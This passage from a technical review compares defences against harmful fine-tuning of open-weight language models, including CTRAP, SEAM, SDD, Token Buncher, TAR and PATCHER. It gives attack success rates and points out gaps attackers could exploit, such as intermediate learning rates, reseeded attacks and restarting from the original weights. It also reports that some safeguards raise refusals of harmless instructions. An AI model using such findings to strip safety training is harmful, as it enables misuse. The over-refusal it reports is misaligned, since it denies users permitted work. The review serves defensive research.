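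Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used CTRAP's default settings on models that Yi and colleagues had not tried. The other older defences in their comparison also caused much damage, so the retraining itself may be part of the cause. But a drop of almost 30 points is too large to attribute to a slightly unsuitable setting without further tests. A developer considering CTRAP should measure ordinary ability immediately after adding the trap.

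### How the harmful direction is chosen

The trap depends on predicting how an attacker's training will change the weights. Yi and colleagues drew the harmful calibration examples and the attackers' examples from the same collection, BeaverTails, though no example appeared in both. This makes the test favourable to CTRAP, because an attacker interested in malware, for example, might use data that produces quite different gradients. Yi and colleagues did not test such a case.

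The protection also depends on the size of the simulated step. With 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 2.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 8.4% at 0.05, 10.8% at 0.5 and 12.2% at 0.01. These runs appear to use Llama2-7B, whose rate without CTRAP was 13.0%, so the wrong step size can remove nearly all of the protection. The method is similarly sensitive to the weight $\lambda$, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 also brought the rate to 12.2%. Yi and colleagues suspect that the collapse term then interferes with alignment. The toy model shows one way this could happen. A higher $h$ brings the simulated step closer to collapse, so the second term pushes $h$ upwards, against the alignment loss.

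CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, whereas Henderson and colleagues needed to simulate several for good protection. The real attacks ran for 200 to 1,000 steps, if the paper's stated batch size and 20 passes over the data apply throughout. One long step may approximate many short ones while the harmful gradient keeps roughly the same direction, but the approximation gets worse as that direction changes.

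An attacker can also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program samples several answers from the model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires harmful requests and a scoring program, but no harmful answers to imitate. Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B this way with four algorithms. With one of them, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 45.0% without protection and 34.5% with CTRAP. On StrongREJECT, a second set of requests, the rates were 78.6% and 68.7%. All the older defences that Feng and colleagues tested stopped working within 50 training steps.

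### Legitimate training that could trigger it

CTRAP's formula simulates a harmful step but no harmless one. The alignment term keeps the model working at its present weights, and nothing in the formula asks that it keep working after a customer's training. Selectivity depends on harmless gradients being different enough from harmful ones. (SEAM, a related design, trains the two to point in opposing directions.)

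If $g_u$ is the gradient of a customer's data and $g_h$ that of the harmful set, a step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the model along the harmful direction by

$$\eta\,\frac{g_u \cdot g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert}.$$

This is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. Training on film reviews or news categories probably comes close. Training a model for a customer who wants it to stop refusing harmless questions about drugs or weapons is a much harder case, since the examples would reward the same kind of compliance as the harmful set. Training on toxicology reports, software vulnerability reports or crime fiction might also overlap with the harmful direction.

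Long training on ordinary data could also be a risk. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals. If such training moves a model towards compliance with harmful requests, it may also move a protected model towards collapse. Yi and colleagues' three tasks, with 500 examples each, are too narrow to settle this, and none involves a topic close to those that models refuse.

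### A customer with a few bad examples

Some customers will upload harmful examples without knowing it. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another defence for fine-tuning services, includes this case in its threat model. For instance, a shop that trains a model on its customer-service logs may include abusive messages and a few abusive replies.

Suppose that, in the toy model, harmless examples don't move $h$ at all and a purely harmful dataset takes $h$ to 0.5. With the same number of small steps, a dataset with 5% harmful examples would take $h$ to about 0.03, and one with 25% would take it to about 0.16. With $w$ at 28, the first customer's model would write "error" about once in 420 words and the second customer's about once in 14. The first customer might not notice for weeks, while the second customer's model could still sort reviews but couldn't write a letter.

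Yi and colleagues report how safe the models were after training on mixed data, but not how well they did the customer's task. This omission matters most for the 5% mixture, which has 25 harmful examples at the default size of 500. Even without CTRAP, the attack success rate on Gemma2-9B was only 4.7% at this mixture. If the trap damaged the model in this case, an honest customer would lose a great deal for a small gain in safety.

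The customer would also be unable to tell what had gone wrong, because a stray "error" looks like a software fault. A provider could reduce the problem by filtering uploads first and naming the examples it rejects. Anyone who knows the collapse token can easily measure how often the finished model predicts it on ordinary text, so the provider could also run this check and warn the customer before delivery.

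Nguyen and colleagues also warn that safeguards a provider installs once, before fine-tuning, may not withstand long training or high learning rates. A provider can cap both, but the attacker chooses them when the model is open-weight. Yi and colleagues did not test CTRAP under those conditions.

### SDD and Token Buncher

Two designs from later in 2025 are also meant to leave an attacker with a useless model. In Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which needs no simulated attack, Chen and colleagues train the model to respond to harmful requests with good but unrelated answers. For example, it responds to a question about bullying a child with a paragraph about J. K. Rowling. They reason that harmful fine-tuning must make these answers less likely, and that this will damage the model's general ability to write good answers.

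Llama2-7B-chat protected with SDD scored 47.0 on MMLU before fine-tuning, 49.1 after harmless fine-tuning and 29.3 after harmful fine-tuning. Guessing would give about 25. The paper does not give an unprotected model's score after the same attack, so some of the fall may come from the attack itself. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of the protected model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80% of the unprotected model's.

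Token Buncher, Feng and colleagues' own method, defends against attacks that use reinforcement learning, which works by comparing different answers to the same request. It trains the model to be almost certain of its refusal when a request is harmful, so the sampled answers barely differ and the attacker's scores provide little training signal. It also spreads random noise over the unlikely tokens, so that an attack that does move probability away from the refusal makes nonsense more likely. In the test on Qwen2.5-7B where the attack success rate against CTRAP was 34.5%, the rate against Token Buncher was 0.75%. Before any attack, the protected model's accuracy on GSM8K was 87.6%, less than two points below the original model's. The attack success rate rose to 13.5% when the attackers trained on requests unlike those used to build the defence.

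## SEAM: setting harmful and ordinary learning against each other

CTRAP's formula steers harmful training towards collapse but includes no harmless training for comparison. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (first posted in May 2025), uses both kinds. It adjusts the weights until the gradient for harmful examples opposes the gradient for ordinary ones, so anyone who then trains the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at writing ordinary text.

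Suppose a model has only two weights, and its gradient is $g_h = (1, 0)$ on harmful examples and $g_o = (-0.8, 0.6)$ on ordinary ones. An attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_h$, which moves the weights by $(-\eta, 0)$. Each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta, \qquad \Delta L_o \approx (-0.8)(-\eta) = 0.8\,\eta.$$

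The harmful loss falls, as the attacker wants, but the ordinary loss rises by $0.8\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $g_o$ were (0.6, 0.8), the same step would lower the ordinary loss by $0.6\eta$, and the attack would not damage ordinary performance.

Conversely, a customer who trains on ordinary examples moves the weights by $(0.8\eta, -0.6\eta)$, which lowers the ordinary loss by $\eta$ and raises the harmful loss by $0.8\eta$. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore make the model slightly harder to misuse.

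### The three loss terms

SEAM measures the opposition by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is −0.8 in the example, and training pushes it down towards −1:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_h \cdot g_o}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_o\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length. If the ordinary gradient is short, a harmful step does little damage even when the gradients are exactly opposed, so a brief attack might succeed before the model deteriorates. SEAM therefore adds an unlearning term, which raises the loss on harmful answers so that an attacker needs more steps:

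$$L_{\text{ul}} = -\log \ell_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The logarithm keeps this term from ruining the model. Raising the harmful loss from 4 to 8 improves the objective only as much as raising it from 2 to 4, so the pressure to raise the loss further weakens as it grows.

A utility term, $L_{\text{up}}$, is the ordinary training loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. The ordinary examples enter only through $g_o$, and no term rewards the model for writing good ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved the model's abilities better than training on ordinary text. They suggest that training on refusals counteracts the unlearning and keeps the hidden states of harmful prompts stable. Without the utility term, the model did little better than guessing on ability tests.

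The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}, \qquad \alpha = 1, \quad \beta = 0.01.$$

### Avoiding second derivatives

Training on $L_{\text{sd}}$ requires its gradient, and since $L_{\text{sd}}$ is itself made of gradients, this involves second derivatives. If $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_o$ are the two gradients scaled to length one, $c$ is their cosine similarity, and $H_h$ and $H_o$ are the Hessians of the two losses, then

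$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_h(\hat g_o - c\,\hat g_h)}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_o(\hat g_h - c\,\hat g_o)}{\lVert g_o\rVert}.$$

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to compute or store.

The formula needs only the product of each Hessian with a single vector, however. That product describes how the gradient changes when the weights move along the vector. SEAM moves the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along it, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference by $\epsilon$:

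$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

For example, the loss $\theta^3$ has the gradient $3\theta^2$ and, at $\theta = 1$, a second derivative of 6. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the approximation gives 6.3, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ it gives 6.003. Wang and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions the error in the full formula also shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. But if $\epsilon$ is too small, the two gradients become nearly identical and rounding errors dominate the difference. The team used 0.001, and found that values of 0.000001 and of 0.01 or more either damaged the model in advance or weakened the trap.

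Computing the term now takes four gradients per step, two at the current weights and two at nearby weights. It still makes SEAM's training take about three times as long, but the developer only has to do this training once.

### Weak and strong attacks

Wang and colleagues built the trap from 4,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, the dataset also used for CTRAP, and 4,000 Alpaca instructions. Training ran for 500 steps with a batch size of eight, or one pass through the data. Their main model was the chat version of Llama2-7B, and they also protected two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models.

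Their default attack fine-tuned the model on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps, and they varied its strength by changing the learning rate. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score for the answers, from 0 to 100, not as an attack success rate. The zero-shot score is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks without further training, where guessing would score about 25. Each entry below averages 20 runs on Llama2-7B and shows the unprotected model first, then the one with SEAM.

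| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^−5 | 47.3 → 2.6 | 51.7 → 47.9 |
| 5 × 10^−5 | 77.5 → 3.1 | 50.6 → 42.7 |
| 8 × 10^−5 | 80.4 → 5.5 | 49.7 → 39.3 |
| 1 × 10^−4 | 78.8 → 0.2 | 49.8 → 25.8 |
| 2 × 10^−4 | 79.5 → 0.0 | 50.2 → 26.6 |

Only the two strongest attacks destroy the model, which then answers every question with a string of short words and punctuation marks. After a weaker attack, the model loses some ability but still works, and it politely declines a question about poisons as usual. The low harmfulness scores are therefore due to resistance to the training in the upper rows and to collapse in the lower rows.

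The gradient term causes the collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attacks hardly affected the zero-shot score. When they reduced its weight $\beta$ to 0.0001, an attack at 10^−4 raised harmfulness to 67.5 and left the zero-shot score at 47.3, giving the attacker a model that was harmful but still capable. The same attack ruined the model at every weight from 0.001 to 1, so SEAM is much less sensitive to this setting than CTRAP is to its own.

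The choice of ordinary text also seems to matter little. A trap built with MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, collapsed at the same learning rates as one built with Alpaca instructions. Self-Destruct, by comparison, probably depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in its calibration set.

Results on the other four models are less clean. Each cell gives the protected model's harmfulness, then its zero-shot score.

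| Model with SEAM | Before the attack | 5 × 10^−5 | 1 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 / 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 / 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 22.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 6.0 / 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 25.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.7 / 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B's worrying score of 52.5 is probably due to the classifier misjudging broken text, because a model that scores no better than guessing is unlikely to give usable instructions.

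Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its zero-shot score stays above 30. They report that no attack compromised Llama2-7B in their main comparison. By this rule, Llama3.2-3B fails at 10^−4 and Llama3.1-8B fails at 5 × 10^−5. Llama2-7B also fails once, in a test where the trap's harmful examples came from half of BeaverTails' 14 categories and the attacker's from the other half. The weakest attack in that test raised harmfulness to 11.7 and left the zero-shot score almost unchanged at 49.7. These failures are modest, since the unprotected Llama 3 models scored about 78 for harmfulness in the corresponding tests and unprotected Llama2-7B scored 27.1. But the two Llama 3 failures lie between the attacks that SEAM resists and those that destroy the model, and an attacker who tried many settings would be looking for such a gap.

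In another test, attackers included ordinary examples to protect the model's abilities. This could work because gradients that are not exactly opposite leave some directions that lower both losses. On Llama2-7B, adding ordinary examples raised harmfulness from 3.1 to at most 9.4 and the zero-shot score from 42.7 to 44.6. The attackers gave ordinary examples at most a fifth of the weight of harmful ones, so the test doesn't show what a larger weight would do. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that preserve a model's abilities to future work.

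The SEAM paper also reports an attempt to repair a collapsed model. Training it for fifty passes over 10,000 harmless, harmful or mixed examples raised its zero-shot score from 24.5 to at most 25.8. The paper takes this as a sign that an attack requires substantial resources. But an attacker with an open-weight model can discard the ruined copy and start again from the original file with a lower learning rate, losing only 250 steps of computation.

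### What honest customers can still do

Before any attack, SEAM lowered the average zero-shot score of Llama2-7B from 51.6 to 50.8 and that of Llama3.1-8B from 61.5 to 55.2. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on ordinary tasks worked about as well with SEAM as without it. Accuracy afterwards was 94.4% with SEAM and 94.0% without it for film reviews, 89.7% and 90.0% for news categories, 51.8% and 51.2% for medical exam questions, and 17.3% and 18.8% for school mathematics. Spectral deformation, which makes all training harder, would have blocked this ordinary fine-tuning too.

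SEAM also did well in two cases that Yi and colleagues left open for CTRAP. The first is a customer whose data contain some harmful examples:

| Share of harmful examples | Harmfulness, without → with SEAM | Zero-shot score, without → with SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 → 4.0 | 51.2 → 51.5 |
| 5% | 27.5 → 5.5 | 53.2 → 52.6 |
| 20% | 76.6 → 9.5 | 51.5 → 50.8 |

Even when one example in five was harmful, the protected model stayed fairly safe and kept its abilities, which is better for an honest customer than a gradual collapse. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share grows, but the differences in their figures are too small to show one.

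The other case is a customer who wants the model to stop refusing harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 2,000 such questions from OR-Bench, paired with suitable answers, and then tested it on XSTest. Refusals of safe questions fell from 16% to 8% with SEAM and from 24% to 14% without it. The protected model still refused 98% of the unsafe questions, compared with 90% for the unprotected one, and its zero-shot score rose slightly. This is the best evidence that SEAM can distinguish sensitive subjects from harmful answers, but the fine-tuning used LoRA, and harmful attacks using LoRA never made the model collapse either. Full fine-tuning on the same questions would be a stricter test.

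### TAR: refusals that should survive an attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) has the opposite aim, which is for an attacked model to keep working and keep refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a training program that simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and checks whether the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The program then changes the original weights to strengthen that preference. A further training term keeps the model's hidden states and predictions for harmless text near their original values. Another version of TAR first scrambles the hidden states for knowledge about weapons, then trains the model to resist relearning it. Its developers claimed that this version withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues found that repeating the developers'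 attacks with different random seeds could be enough to defeat it.

### TamperBench: attackers who search

Developers usually test their own safeguard against a short list of attacks with settings they chose themselves. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, instead searched systematically for the attack settings that did the most harm. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms, and one disturbs the model's internal vectors as it runs. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

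This limit matters for self-destructing models because an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer reason. Without the limit, the search sometimes chose such models. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. With the limit, every attack that ruins the model counts as a successful defence for a design such as SEAM, which fails only if the search finds settings that produce harmful answers and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

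For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one with circuit breakers and one with TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the protected model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

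Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven safeguards to three models, using the settings from the original papers. The seven included SDD, which trains a model to give good but unrelated answers to harmful requests, but not SEAM or CTRAP. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD-protected model's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. SDD should have left attackers with a useless model, but the search evidently found settings that avoided the damage. SEAM works differently, so the result does not directly apply to it, but it makes the intermediate cases in SEAM's own tables more worrying, since Wang and colleagues found them with only five learning rates.

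Safeguards did better against weak attacks. When the attack had at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such an attack resembles a customer accidentally uploading a few bad examples. A provider could reasonably use a safeguard against such accidents, even though it would not stop a determined attacker.

### A second team tests SEAM

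Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM in May 2026. They used Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmful conversations to apply both SEAM and TAR to Llama 3 models of three sizes. To measure how much the safeguards harmed ordinary use, they gave the models Alpaca instructions. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and used the ROUGE-L score to measure how far the answers overlapped with reference answers.

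| Model size | Harmless instructions refused (no safeguard, SEAM, TAR) | ROUGE-L (no safeguard, SEAM, TAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5%, 2.1%, 5.4% | 29.0, 28.9, 22.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.4%, 1.3%, 3.2% | 31.0, 30.2, 27.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.1%, 2.6%, 2.4% | 31.6, 31.3, 28.9 |

SEAM barely changed the quality of the answers, but on the 8B model it raised refusals from one in 1,000 Alpaca instructions to one in 38. These instructions are mostly plain tasks, so this is a high rate for a commercial service. SEAM also lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 68.0 to 63.0, while TAR lowered it to 47.4. Wang and colleagues measured a loss similar to SEAM's five points on Llama3.1-8B, but a much smaller one on Llama2-7B, the model they chose for their main results.

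In a separate comparison on Llama3.1-8B, SEAM gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning, the attack it is designed to stop. The attack success rate was 76.6% without a safeguard, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. Because the judge looked for answers that actually did harm, the high rate with SEAM suggests that most of the attacked model's answers were still coherent. The result contradicts SEAM's published figures. A difference in the training data or settings may explain it, because SEAM has to oppose the gradients that a particular attacker will produce. If so, SEAM transfers less well to new data than the test with unseen BeaverTails categories suggested, since those categories came from the same collection and had the same style. This is only one failed reproduction, but it gives developers good reason to repeat the test on the model they plan to release before relying on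 SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues also report that people who hold the weights can get harmful answers from models protected with SEAM or TAR without any fine-tuning. Like refusal training, both safeguards leave much of the model's harmful knowledge in place. SEAM's opposed gradients affect only how the model changes during training. Without training, the model is protected only by its refusals and by whatever the unlearning term has suppressed. SEAM therefore needs another safeguard to cover attacks that don't involve training. Pruning is a natural candidate because it targets the harmful ability itself, and SEAM might make that ability harder to restore. The two could also interfere, since deleting weights changes the gradients that SEAM has arranged.

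Kuo and colleagues also tried training models to withstand a simulated version of the bypass. This made the bypass less effective but didn't stop it. The training also increased the share of harmless instructions that a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters refused, from 0% to 11% when used alone and from 3% to 9% when added to SEAM.

### Longer simulated attacks

Simulating a long attack during training is expensive if the program has to repeat it for every update, as TAR does. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June, describes a cheaper procedure called PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original weights $\theta$ to refuse harmful requests both as they are and with that change added:

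$$L = \tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta + \delta) + \tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{refusal}}(\theta).$$

The program reuses the same $\delta$ for 1,000 updates before simulating a new attack. This takes 4,500 attack steps over 15 rounds, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. Reuse works because the weights change slowly, so an old $\delta$ remains a fair approximation of a new attack for a while, but not indefinitely. The success rate on AdvBench after harmful fine-tuning was 8.8% with a new attack every 200 updates and 18.2% with one every 1,000.

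The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and an attack of 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The attack changed all the model's weights, which is harder to resist than a LoRA attack. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 56.0% after ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, at 91.2%, so the researchers' version of TAR may have suited this model poorly. Training took 2.25 hours for PATCHER, one hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

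The improvement came mainly from longer simulation. Protection was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to about 300, and improved slowly after that. This is relevant to CTRAP, which simulates a single step, and to SEAM, which looks only at gradients near the current weights. A developer could in principle replace PATCHER's refusal loss on the attacked weights with CTRAP's collapse loss, though the paper does not test this combination.

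PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, which TAR did not. PAIR's success rate fell from 95.5% to 53.5%, and GCG's from 53.5% to 15.0%. But protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and it depended on the source of the harmful examples. When they came from the Toxic-DPO dataset instead of BeaverTails, the attack success rate on AdvBench was still 71.4%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary safety training.
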